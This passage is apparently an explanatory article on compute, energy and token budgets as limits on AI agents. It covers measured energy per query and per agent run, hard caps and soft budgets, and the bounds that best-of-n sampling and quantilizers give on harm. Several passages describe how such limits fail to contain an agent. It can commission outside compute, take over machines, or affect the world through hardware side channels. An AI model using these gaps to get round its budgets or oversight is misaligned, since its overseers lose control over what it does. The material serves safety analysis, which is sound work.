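# Compute, energy and inference budgets as limits on an AI system's physical footprint

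## What does it mean to cap an AI system's thinking?

A compute budget limits how much calculation, or compute, an AI system may perform on a task. Engineers measure compute in operations, in hours of chip time or, as a proxy, in tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. Developers mostly set these limits to control bills and waiting times. Some writers on AI safety also see them as a way to reduce risk, because limiting how much a system can think might limit how much damage it can do, and a token limit is much easier to specify than a definition of damage.

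Whether that hope is sound depends on what a system can cause while it thinks. A side effect is a change in the world that the task did not require. Some side effects come from the thinking itself, which uses power and machines, and others come from what the system does with its conclusions.

### Tokens and the agent loop

Inference is running a trained model to produce output, while training produces the model itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes inference in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The user's text first becomes a sequence of tokens, integers that each point to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model generates new tokens in reply, and software turns those back into text. The model generates one token at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. A 200-token response therefore takes 200 passes,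 according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. This makes the token count a rough measure of compute.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI says in its guide to its reasoning models that they generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these reasoning tokens per response. Users of its programming interface cannot see the tokens, but OpenAI bills them as output, and they count toward the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call.

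An agent is a model in a loop with tools. The software around the model sends it a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request such as "list the files in this folder". If the model returns a tool call, the software carries out the request, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model for the next step. The loop ends when a response contains no tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

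Because each call replays the whole conversation, token use grows faster than the conversation does. If every call adds 1,000 tokens, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long after 100 calls, but the model has received 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or about 5 million. Providers reduce the extra computation by caching earlier results and reusing them when the start of the prompt has not changed. Bolin says that with caching, the compute needed to run the model grows roughly linearly. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on cheaper coding agents, notes that caching lowers the price of replayed text but not the number of tokens processed. Token counts are therefore a somewhat less accurate measure of compute in long agent runs, since a cached token still counts as a token but needs little fresh calculation.

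Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured how large these totals get. They had eight models attempt 500 real software issues, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and most of those were input tokens. On the same issue, a model's most expensive run cost about twice as much as its cheapest on average, and 30 times as much in the extreme case. Accuracy levelled off in the more expensive runs. The models' predictions of their own token use were too low, and their correlation with actual use never rose above 0.39. Since neither developers nor models can reliably predict how many tokens a task will take, a tight cap will stop some runs that were about to succeed, and a loose one will rarely take effect.

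### Why thinking counts as an action

Textbook theories of rational choice leave all of this out. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, illustrates the omission with a character named Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses buttons, but his thinking happens outside the game and affects it only through the buttons. The standard mathematical model of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, works the same way. The agent sends an action to the environment and receives an observation and a reward, but its calculations happen outside the environment. They could not happen inside it, because AIXI is uncomputable and the environments it reasons about are computable. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic".

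Emmy, who plays real life, is an embedded agent because she is made of the same pieces as the world she acts on. Demski and Garrabrant mostly care about how this complicates the theory of choice, for instance how Emmy can reason about a world that contains her and is bigger than she is. For budgets, the relevant consequence is simpler: Emmy's thinking is itself an event in her world. Alexei can deliberate without affecting the game, but a language model deliberating in a data centre draws power, gives off heat and occupies chips before it produces any visible words.

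If thinking is part of the world, a designer can penalize an AI system for it. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a forum post, starts from this idea and proposes an objective that includes a penalty for the agent's own computation. The post acknowledges that such a penalty is hard to specify, because it would have to cover thinking that the agent hands to other systems but not all the thinking that humans will do in future.

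That difficulty also follows from Demski and Garrabrant's picture. Alexei's controller has buttons that can all be listed, but in their account embedded agents like Emmy have no well-defined input and output channels. Emmy may also start other optimizing processes as part of her own reasoning, on purpose or by accident. If she writes a search program and runs it on a second computer, there is no obvious fact about whether the search is part of her thinking or something she did, but a budget on her thinking still has to either count it or leave it out.

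### From a bug report to its effects

Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes a common way to have an agent fix a bug on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A maintainer writes a comment that mentions Claude, Anthropic's model, and asks it to fix a type error in the user dashboard. GitHub starts a rented machine, called a runner, where the agent reads the code, reasons about the fault, edits files and posts its progress as a comment.

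The direct footprint of this job is the energy, water and machine time that the model's own computation uses, and the heat it gives off. This footprint occurs in the data centre that serves the model and grows with the number of tokens the agent reads and writes, though how many joules those tokens take is a separate question.

The agent will probably also run the project's tests. The energy and compute used to run them are commissioned resources, meaning resources that other machines or agents use because the system set them to work. Anthropic tells users that each run consumes API tokens and GitHub Actions minutes. The tokens roughly correspond to the agent's direct footprint and the minutes to commissioned resources, though some of the minutes go to running the agent itself because the runner also hosts its loop. A pushed change can also start the project's automatic checks on more machines,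 and a comment from one agent can trigger another. Anthropic's integration rejects requests from bots by default to keep them from triggering Claude in a loop.

The agent also has effects through its outputs. As Bolin says of Codex, an agent's output includes the changes its tool calls make to the machine it works on, as well as its closing message. The agent can also push changes to the code and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge them. If the maintainer merges a good fix, the dashboard works again, but if the fix also drops a permission check and nobody notices, customers may be able to read each other's data for months. The bad patch might be shorter than the good one and might have taken less thought. The same holds for jobs where the outputs could be emails or payments.

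Commissioned resources do begin with an output, since the agent has to issue a command to start the tests. But they deserve their own heading because their use can be metered. The runner's minutes appear on a bill, while no meter measures the harm done by a missing permission check.

### Hard caps, soft budgets and compute penalties

A hard cap is a limit that something outside the model enforces by stopping the computation. OpenAI lets developers set a maximum number of output tokens for a response, including reasoning tokens. Generation stops when the model reaches that limit, which may happen before it produces any visible answer, and the developer still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. Docker's *Budget*, a documentation page for the company's agent software, describes a hard cap on an entire run with several agents. The developer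 can set limits of, for example, 50 cents, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes of working time, and the run stops when it exceeds any of them. The software checks only between turns, so a run can exceed a limit by the amount used in the current turn.

A soft budget is a limit that is given to the model but not enforced. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a current example, in which the developer sets a number of tokens for the whole agent loop and the model receives a running countdown, which it uses to pace its work and wrap up. Anthropic calls this "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and warns that the model may occasionally exceed the budget when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. It tells developers who need a ceiling to also set a hard cap on each request.

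A compute penalty lowers the agent's score for each unit of compute it uses. Developers apply it during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward and is adjusted to earn more. Training libraries now include such penalties. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.reward_functions* documents one that lowers the reward for responses over a maximum length, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists a similar function. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a length penalty as a "soft constraint", but the penalty works differently from a soft budget because the model need never see a number.

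Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, give a full formula. They trained a small bug-fixing model at Microsoft Research and found that its reasoning got longer with each round of training, so from the third round on they used this reward for successful runs:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1, & n \le N \\ 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N), & n > N \end{cases}$$

Here n is the number of tokens the model generated, N is the number it can generate without penalty, and α sets how steep the penalty is. A run at twice the allowance loses about 0.69α, and a run at ten times the allowance loses about 2.3α. The penalty curbed the growth in length without noticeably hurting performance, but it applies only to runs that complete the task and solve it. A failed run scores zero whatever its length, even though failures often use many tokens. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the issues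 that all of them failed than on those that all of them solved. The penalty also no longer applies once training ends. The model keeps a learned habit of brevity, but that habit doesn't cap the length of any particular run.

### What the meter counts

Developers set these limits in tokens, seconds or money. None of the controls described above can be set in joules, although energy is the measure closest to the direct footprint. Each unit also has gaps. In Docker's system, for example, a model with no pricing data, such as one on a private server, adds nothing to the spending total until the developer enters a price.

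Even "tokens" can mean several things. Anthropic gives the example of a short run in which an agent audits code for security problems. The model generates 5,000 tokens and calls a tool, reads 2,800 tokens of results, generates 4,000 more with a second call, reads another 1,200, and writes a 6,000-token report. Anthropic counts this run as 19,000 tokens. The other figures below are calculated from the same example, and the Docker figure assumes that replayed text counts as input every time.

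| What the limit counts | Size of the same run, in tokens |
|---|---|
| New text, both generated and read (Anthropic's task budget) | 19,000 |
| Generated text only (Kim and colleagues' penalty) | 15,000 |
| All input and output across the run (Docker's budget) | about 35,800 |
| The longest single response (OpenAI's output cap) | 6,000 |

A cap of 10,000 tokens would stop this run under Docker's rule, but the run would never reach that cap under OpenAI's rule, which applies to each response separately and doesn't limit the number of responses.

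None of the four counts includes the work that the audit tool did on its own machine. Anthropic's meter would count the tool's 2,800 tokens of results the same way whether they took a second or a day to compute, and a command that prints nothing would add only the few tokens needed to write it. The counts also don't reflect what the commands do, since deleting a customer database takes about as many tokens as listing its contents.

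If token counts track energy use well enough, a hard cap on tokens seems to limit the direct footprint best of the three kinds of effect, because it stops the process that draws the power. How well a cap limits commissioned resources depends largely on whether usage on the other machines counts toward it. Effects through outputs are the hardest to limit, because a cap could do so only indirectly, by making the system search less hard for extreme plans or by leaving it too little compute to work them out.

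## How much energy does thinking use, and does capping it bound the effects?

A cap on tokens limits energy use only as well as token counts predict it. Checking how well they do requires measurements of real systems, and the companies that run the largest models have published very few. The best figure comes from Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), or about 860 joules, in May 2025. That is a little less than a television uses in nine seconds.

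### What a query uses

Google's engineers calculated the energy Gemini uses per prompt from live traffic. They measured power at the supply units of the machines that serve Gemini and, for each machine and hour, multiplied it by the time the machine spent on Gemini. They multiplied each result by the site's power usage effectiveness, the ratio of all the electricity a data centre uses to the part that reaches its computers, then divided the total by the number of prompts.

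The AI chips account for 0.14 Wh of the result. The host machines' processors and memory add 0.06 Wh, idle machines that Google keeps ready for surges add 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead add 0.02 Wh. The figure leaves out training, outside networks and the user's own device. Google got 0.10 Wh when it counted only the active chips at its most efficient sites, which is closer to the method most benchmarks use.

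Google's median of 0.24 Wh doesn't show how much energy use varies among prompts to the same model, because Google averaged the energy over all the prompts that each model served. It then ranked the models by that average and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts, the ones a cap would cut short, use a disproportionate amount of energy. Some of these prompts have very high token counts.

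Other estimates for ordinary chat are close to Google's. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, a Microsoft study (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), used hardware power and token throughput to calculate a median of 0.31 Wh for models with more than 200 billion parameters. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, includes five independent figures between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh for mainstream chat services.

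Reasoning uses more energy. Oviedo and colleagues estimated that a query 15 times longer than usual uses 3.91 Wh. In *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), Chung, Wu and colleagues measured open models on current NVIDIA chips and found that a response to a reasoning problem took an average of 4,625 joules (1.3 Wh), against 184 joules for a chat response. These figures cover only the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. The reasoning responses were about ten times as long, and each token also took more energy. With Qwen 3 32B, a model that can run with or without reasoning, a token took 0.312 joules in problem solving and 0.151 in conversation. Long responses fill up the GPU's memory, so it could handle only 128 reasoning requests at once, compared with 512 conversations.

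### What an agent run uses

No provider has published energy measurements for its agents, so the measured values come from researchers running open models on their own machines. For *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter model on a server with two GPUs, using 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. Sensors recorded the power of the whole server, including fans and losses in the power supply, but not the cooling of the building. One task took about 2,989 kilojoules, or 0.83 kilowatt-hours (kWh), roughly 3,500 times the energy of Google's median prompt. The GPUs drew only 56% of the server's power.

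The energy used per coding task can vary widely even within the same benchmark. *AgentStop* (2026), which tested a way to stop runs likely to fail early on consumer devices, reports about 3.0 Wh for a failed SWE-bench task, less than a two-hundredth of what Luo and colleagues measured. The model in *AgentStop* activates only a small part of its parameters for each token and ran on low-power hardware, whereas Luo and colleagues' server drew about 1.4 kilowatts throughout.

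| Job | Energy | What the figure includes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 Wh | Chips, host and idle machines, cooling | Measured in live service |
| Average reasoning response (Chung and colleagues) | 1.3 Wh | GPUs only | Measured with many requests at once |
| Competition maths problem, thinking on (Luo and colleagues) | 87 Wh | Whole server | Measured one request at a time |
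| Failed coding task (*AgentStop*) | 3.0 Wh | Processor and GPU | Measured on a consumer device |
| Coding task (Luo and colleagues) | 830 Wh | Whole server, including the tests it ran | Measured one task at a time |
| Task delegated to a commercial agent (Bahi) | 150 Wh | Server and cooling | Estimated from one analyst's token logs |

Only the last row concerns the commercial agents most people use. Bahi gives it a range of 60 to 290 Wh and calls the agent figures the least certain in the database. Much of the uncertainty comes from the cached text that agents reread at every step, because nobody outside the providers knows how much energy a cached token takes.

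Energy estimates can depend heavily on how cached tokens are counted. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), agents designed an ammonia plant, generating about 3 million tokens and reading 565 million from the cache. The design work used about 6 kWh if reading cached tokens takes no energy, and about 116 kWh if it takes as much as processing fresh input.

### From tokens to joules

The conversion itself is simple:

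$$\text{energy} = \text{tokens} \times \text{joules per token} \times \text{data-centre overhead}$$

Suppose a cap allows 10,000 output tokens. When Luo and colleagues kept their server busy with 16 chat requests a second, it used 0.92 joules per output token. With Google's average overhead of 1.09, the cap allows 10,000 × 0.92 × 1.09, or about 10 kilojoules (2.8 Wh). When the same server ran the same model as a single coding agent, it used 58.4 joules per output token. At that rate, the same cap allows about 637 kilojoules (177 Wh), 63 times as much.

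Most of that gap comes from batching, in which a GPU serves many requests together and spreads much of its work and idle power across them. When an agent runs alone, all of that energy counts toward its own requests. The agent also rereads a growing conversation while writing few tokens, which raises the energy per token written. The server also keeps drawing power while the agent waits for its tools.

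Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, split the GPU energy of a batch of requests into a fixed part and a part that grows with the output:

$$E(N) = E_{\text{fixed}} + N \times E_{\text{step}}$$

Here N is the number of tokens the model writes for each request, E_fixed includes the energy for reading the prompts, and E_step is the energy to write one more token for every request in the batch. Energy per output token ranged from 0.19 joules to 84.8 joules across the settings tested, a 447-fold spread. The lowest figure came from a 1-billion-parameter model that handled 16 requests together and wrote 128 tokens for each. The highest came from an 8-billion-parameter model that handled one request at a time and read 8,192 tokens to write ten.

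That spread is a little misleading because it leaves out input tokens. Counting both input and output, the two extremes become about 0.04 and 0.10 joules per token, less than a threefold difference. This seems to favor capping input and output together, as Docker's budget does, but a combined count can still be a poor measure of energy, since writing a token usually takes more energy than reading one, and writing takes more energy per token as the text grows. With the same GPU type, batch size and prompt length, the 8-billion-parameter model's energy per token (input and output together) rises by a factor of 20, from about 0.11 joules when it writes 128 tokens to about 2.2 joules when it writes 8,192.

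Context length explains much of this rise. To write each token, the model reads stored results for all the preceding text, so later tokens require more memory traffic. Context length may also explain why two of the studies seem to disagree about reasoning. Luo and colleagues found that turning thinking on changed energy per token by less than 1%, and that the whole increase in energy use came from longer output. Chung and colleagues found that energy per token roughly doubled. But Luo and colleagues ran one request at a time, so a long response couldn't take up room needed by other requests.

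Energy per token also depends on the model and the hardware. Chung and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter model that activates about 3 billion parameters per token used 3.56 times less energy per token than a conventional model of about the same total size. For language models, newer GPUs used a median of 35% less energy than the previous generation, although they used more in some configurations. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) calculates 0.37 joules per output token for a 120-billion-parameter model from its size and the hardware's specifications. That is less than half of what Luo and colleagues measured for a 27-billion-parameter model under the best conditions, though their figure covers the whole server. Energy use also changes quickly. Google's energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, mostly because of better models, so a token cap set in 2024 would probably have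 allowed a quite different amount of energy by 2025.

Lowering the token cap reduced energy use in the most direct test. Vellaisamy and colleagues capped three small reasoning models at 64, 256 and 1,024 reasoning tokens, and energy rose with the cap for every model and task they tested. On an H100 GPU, Qwen3-8B used an average of 317, 1,025 and 2,351 joules per maths problem at the three caps. A 16-fold increase in the cap led to 7.4 times the energy, because the model could stop early and the cap did not cover the final answer. But under the same 1,024-token cap and on the same GPU, the average ranged from 1,170 to 3,149 joules depending on the model and the task.

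*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) estimates that doubling the reasoning budget of a 1.7-billion-parameter model multiplies its energy use by 3.35. *Compression Method Matters* (2026) reports measurements from a similarly small model in which shortening prompts cut the total number of tokens by 17.4% but energy use by only 4.8%. A developer can expect a lower token cap to save some energy, but can't calculate the saving from the change in the cap alone.

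On a machine that serves only one agent, running time may be a better measure of energy use than token count. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) measured agents that design and repair electronic circuits in a simulator. A run that used its whole 230,000-token budget took about 400 kilojoules, but a run's energy use depended almost entirely on its duration. Luo and colleagues' server likewise drew roughly 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts whether the task was chat, maths or coding. A ten-minute limit on that server would allow at most about 0.23 kWh, whatever the token count. This doesn't carry over easily to a commercial service, where thousands of users share the machines.

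Limiting power instead of energy can increase energy use. When Luo and colleagues lowered the limit on each GPU from 400 to 300 watts, reasoning became 3.1 times slower and each token took 2.5 times as much energy, because the rest of the server kept drawing power during the extra time.

Researchers often avoid measuring compute in joules, partly because energy use depends on the hardware. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained game-playing agents with a penalty for computing, and they counted compute in decisions because watt-hours would have depended on the machine. A token budget also allows the same amount of text on any machine, though the energy used to process that text varies.

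### Many small queries

Even a perfect limit on each query does little to limit the total. If a service allows 10,000 tokens per query and answers a million queries a day, it can use ten billion tokens a day without any query exceeding the limit. Oviedo and colleagues' estimate for long queries is equivalent to about 2.8 joules per output token, including overhead. At that rate, the service would use 7.8 megawatt-hours a day, or about 2.8 gigawatt-hours a year.

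That is small compared with data centres' total electricity use. Bahi cites the International Energy Agency's estimate of 415 terawatt-hours for 2024, about 1.5% of the world's consumption, and its projection of 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Gartner, a market research firm, expects 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, with servers built for AI accounting for 31%. The imagined service would use about 1/200,000 of Gartner's total. But the 10,000-token rule doesn't prevent a thousand such services, or one service with a billion queries.

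Agents can easily reach such volumes. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes a 15-day software project in which one main Claude session delegated work to 166 others. Together they read 4.73 billion tokens, almost half of the imagined service's daily total. The average model call read about 254,000 tokens, which implies more than 18,000 calls. A cap on each call would not have limited the number of calls.

Bahi estimates that a billion short chat messages a day draw about 14 megawatts on average, a minor load for the power grid. If a billion people each sent twenty short messages and delegated ten tasks to agents every day, they would draw about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as Gartner expects from all data centres in 2026. Bahi presents this as an illustration of scale, and it depends on the uncertain estimate of 150 Wh per task. The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* raises the question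 of how the low figures for single queries fit with the enormous growth in total demand. Bahi's calculation helps explain this, because the low figures describe chat rather than agent tasks.

Greater efficiency doesn't bound total energy use either; only a cap on the total does. The energy used by a Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, yet estimates of total data-centre consumption kept rising.

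### What an energy cap guarantees

Suppose an operator meters all the energy that an AI system's own computation uses and cuts the power when the total reaches a fixed number of joules. What does this guarantee?

An energy cap limits the heat a computer gives off, because practically all the electricity it uses ends up as heat. It also limits cooling water, as long as the cooling system stays the same. Google calculates its water use by multiplying energy by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour. The cap limits machine time too, because a GPU with a model loaded draws power even when it computes nothing, so a system with a fixed supply of energy can't occupy a chip forever. In Vellaisamy and colleagues' measurements, this idle power made up a median of about half the energy of a request. The cap also limits average power over any given period, but peak power depends on the hardware.

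These guarantees hold whatever the system's goals are. An agent that would otherwise keep rechecking its answer has to stop when the budget runs out. A total cap on energy also addresses the concern that an AI system might take over ever more machines for its own deliberation, provided the meter covers all of those machines.

A token cap also limits how much an agent can output. If a typical command takes 50 tokens, an agent with 10,000 output tokens can issue at most 200 commands. The cap doesn't limit the effects of those commands, because one command can start a program that repeats an action a million times without using any more tokens.

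### Why small energy does not mean small effects

An energy cap limits the energy an AI system uses to choose a message, but not the energy used by whatever the message sets off. When an agent tells a bank to transfer money, the bank supplies the energy for the transfer. When it tells a factory to start a production line, the factory's power supply runs the line. The message only triggers these processes, and no physical law ties the energy needed for the trigger to the size of the process. For example, an agent needs nearly the same number of tokens to transfer ten pounds as to transfer ten million.

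The ammonia plant that agents designed in *ChemE-as-Code* would import 36.8 megawatts of electricity. The upper estimate for the agents' work, 116 kWh, equals about 11 seconds of that supply. Running the plant at that level for a year would use nearly three million times as much energy as designing it. This comparison counts only electricity. A serious mistake in the design might also injure people or release ammonia, and the agents could have used no more energy making the mistake than avoiding it.

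Before the plant was built, engineers would review the drawings and a company would have to decide to go ahead. These checks limit the effects because people can refuse, and they would work just as well if the agents had used a hundred times the energy.

Orenstein and colleagues' game-playing agents are a small experimental counterpart. Standard agents of this type choose an action 12 times a second. Theirs could choose how long to hold each action, up to two-thirds of a second, and were penalized for every decision. The agents learned to decide only 3.6 times a second on average, which cut their compute by a factor of 3.4. With the same amount of training compute, they also scored higher than standard agents in 75% of the 46 games. They kept acting between decisions, since holding down a button takes almost no computation. Video games are very different from payments or power plants, but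 in these games less thinking per second clearly didn't mean less effect on the environment.

High energy use also doesn't imply a large effect. In Luo and colleagues' tests, competition maths problems took an average of 87 Wh each with thinking on, and each answer was only a number, while a short chat answer that uses about a third of a watt-hour might persuade somebody to stop taking their medicine.

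A tighter budget could still make some harmful plans too difficult for the system to find. Whether it does depends on how the system searches for plans and how much thought a given plan needs, and that amount can't be determined from the energy cap alone.

An embedded agent's computation can also affect the world without sending any message, because it runs on physical hardware. Chips warm their surroundings, give off weak electromagnetic signals and can sometimes disturb the contents of nearby memory, so closing every official output channel doesn't fully separate a computation from the world. These effects usually take very little energy, and a budget that leaves enough for useful work will leave enough for them too. The sensible defences are hardware design and physical isolation. An energy budget does limit the total heat, but it doesn't limit what a nearby sensor might learn from a change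 in temperature.

### Energy consumed and energy commissioned

One can often meter commissioned resources in the same unit as the thinking, which allows a simple ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{energy commissioned}}{\text{energy consumed}}$$

In Luo and colleagues' coding runs, the 0.83 kWh per task covers both the agent's model and the tools it calls. The model runs on GPUs, which draw about 800 watts while it generates text. When the agent calls a tool, for example to run a project's tests, the GPUs' draw falls to about 150 watts and the server's ordinary processors do the work. If the tests had run on a rented runner, as in the dashboard example, they would have appeared on a different bill.

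Now suppose an agent spends the same 0.83 kWh on a task and ends by launching a training job on 100 servers. If each server draws 1.4 kilowatts, as theirs did, and the job runs for 24 hours, it uses

$$100 \times 1.4\ \text{kW} \times 24\ \text{h} = 3{,}360\ \text{kWh}$$

so R is about 4,000. If the agent writes "240 hours" in place of "24", R rises to about 40,000 with practically no change in the energy consumed. A cap of 1 kWh on the agent's own thinking would permit either job. The example is invented, although some real agents have put computing resources to uses that nobody assigned, as a later section describes.

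R depends on the agent's access to other machines. An agent with no such access has an R of zero however long it thinks, while the same agent with a company's cloud account can reach whatever R the account allows. Spending limits, quotas and permissions on the other machines therefore set the practical upper limit on commissioned energy. Whether a budget should count those machines' usage as the agent's own depends partly on how delegation is accounted for.

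The ratio also depends on which thinking is counted. The launch command alone might take 100 tokens, or about 1.6 Wh at the rate Luo and colleagues measured for agents, which would give the one-day job an R of about two million. When an agent launches several jobs in one long session, there may be no good way to assign tokens to jobs. For a budget, it seems simpler to report and limit energy consumed and energy commissioned separately (for example, 0.83 kWh and 3,360 kWh).

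A high R isn't necessarily bad. Someone may have requested the training job, in which case the 3,360 kWh are not a side effect. A low R doesn't show that an agent's actions were harmless either, since a database server needs only a few joules to carry out an agent's command to delete a customer database.

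## Does less thinking mean milder optimization?

Whether a tight budget keeps a system from finding harmful plans depends on how rare those plans are among the ones it considers and how it searches.

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, instead of searching for the most extreme solution. The *Mild optimization* entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of asking an AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer stops after painting the car, while an AI that optimizes too hard might fill galaxies with pink cars.

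Giving the AI a goal with a ceiling doesn't fix this. Suppose it scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing to its score. The AI can never be certain that it has succeeded, and a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success beats one with a 0.999 chance. Spare cars and repeated inspections would each raise the odds slightly. Arbital points out that if every plan has a slightly better alternative that takes one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule), the AI has reason to use up all the energy in the universe. A hard cap would limit the energy the AI uses for its own thinking, but the AI could still use other machines to make success slightly more likely.

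Less search might help because people leave things out when they write down a goal. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Most trading plans don't crash the market, and one that does so profitably is probably hard to find. An agent will most likely miss it if it compares only ten plans, but might find it if it compares ten billion.

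### When a cap does bound harm

For one kind of search, this intuition becomes a theorem. In best-of-n sampling, a model draws n candidate outputs independently and keeps the one that scores highest. The base distribution gives the probability P(y) that the model produces output y in a single draw. An output can win only if it turns up among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times P(y). So if Pₙ(y) is the probability that y wins,

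$$P_n(y) \le n\,P(y)$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability for the case where no two outputs have the same score. If F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower, then

$$P_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

F(y) and F⁻(y) differ by P(y), and raising two numbers between 0 and 1 to the nth power multiplies the gap between them by at most n, which gives the same bound.

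Now let H(y) be the harm that output y does, where harm is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the bound by H(y) and adding up over all outputs gives

$$\sum_y P_n(y)\,H(y) \le n \sum_y P(y)\,H(y)$$

Expected harm is therefore at most n times the expected harm of a single answer. This holds for any scoring rule, even one that accidentally rewards harm.

Suppose one output in a million is bad and n is 1,000. The chance of choosing a bad output is then at most about one in a thousand, and it gets that high only if bad outputs score above all others. If the score is unrelated to harm, the chance stays at one in a million, and if bad outputs score poorly, it falls almost to zero.

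A token cap can enforce this limit on n. If each answer takes 500 tokens, a cap of 500,000 tokens allows 1,000 draws, and a cap of 50,000 allows 100 and lowers the bound to one in ten thousand. But the bound applies to each query separately. A service that runs best-of-1,000 on a million queries a day could produce up to about 1,000 bad outputs a day, compared with an average of one with a single draw per query.

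Researchers more often describe the effect of best-of-n with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made each output:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_n\,\|\,P) = \sum_y P_n(y)\log\frac{P_n(y)}{P(y)} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, the bound is about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Many papers had treated the formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when n is small enough that the same output is unlikely to turn up twice.

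For rare disasters, the divergence is a much weaker guarantee than the factor of n. Some other way of changing the model's behaviour, such as further training, could have the same divergence of 5.9 and produce the one-in-a-million output about 48% of the time. Best-of-1,000 can't do that, because it can't make any output more than 1,000 times as likely. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) connects the two measures through the Rényi divergence, which has a parameter α that sets how much weight the largest increases get:

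$$D_\alpha(P_n\,\|\,P) \le \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\frac{n^\alpha}{\alpha(n-1)+1}$$

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL bound. As α grows without limit, it approaches log n, the logarithm of the factor of n. A developer who wants to limit rare harms should therefore look at the largest increase in probability, not only the average.

### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer has a bound of this kind by design. It ranks the possible actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its base probability. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 multiplies each by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 has the same bound as best-of-1,000.

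The random choice protects against errors in the score. Arbital describes an imaginary adversary who can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad without the agent noticing, but who can do only limited damage to the average result of the base distribution. If the agent always chose the outcome that looked best, the adversary could ruin that one. A quantilizer chooses at random from many outcomes, and the adversary can't ruin them all without exceeding the limit on damage.

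Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives a reason to think the adversary is limited in this way when the base distribution comes from human demonstrations. A teacher may forget to penalize some failures, but probably not the mistakes the teacher often makes. If the forgotten failures can only lower the true value, and lower it only slightly on average under the base distribution, quantilizing gives the best guaranteed result.

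A quantilizer doesn't have to think less than a maximizer. It could spend a year working out the ranking and its bound would still be 1/q, because the mildness comes from the random choice at the end. Best-of-n, by contrast, is mild only because n is small. So limited thinking isn't necessary for mild optimization, though it can be an easy way to get it.

In a procedure that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, the model keeps drawing until an output reaches a fixed score. If a fraction w of base outputs reach that score, this takes 1/w draws on average. It also makes each acceptable output 1/w times as likely, which is what a quantilizer with q = w does. More generally, if an agent draws independently and decides when to stop based on what it has drawn so far, no output's probability can rise by a factor larger than the average number of draws.

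With an average of 1,000 draws, rewind-and-repeat beats a single draw from the original model 99.95% of the time, compared with at most 99.90% for best-of-1,000. Rewind-and-repeat also has a higher divergence from the original model, at 6.9 versus at most 5.9. Beirami and colleagues conclude that rewind-and-repeat raises the score more for a given amount of compute, but that best-of-n offers a better trade-off between score and closeness to the original model.

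### A price on thinking

A compute penalty doesn't fix the number of draws, but it can make an agent stop early. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* shows this with a machine that prints tickets. Each ticket costs c and has a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The player can buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the best one.

Suppose the best ticket so far is worth b. A new ticket improves on it only if its number x is higher than b, so the average improvement is

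$$\int_b^1 (x-b)\,dx = \frac{(1-b)^2}{2}$$

Another draw is worth buying only if this exceeds c. The player should therefore stop once

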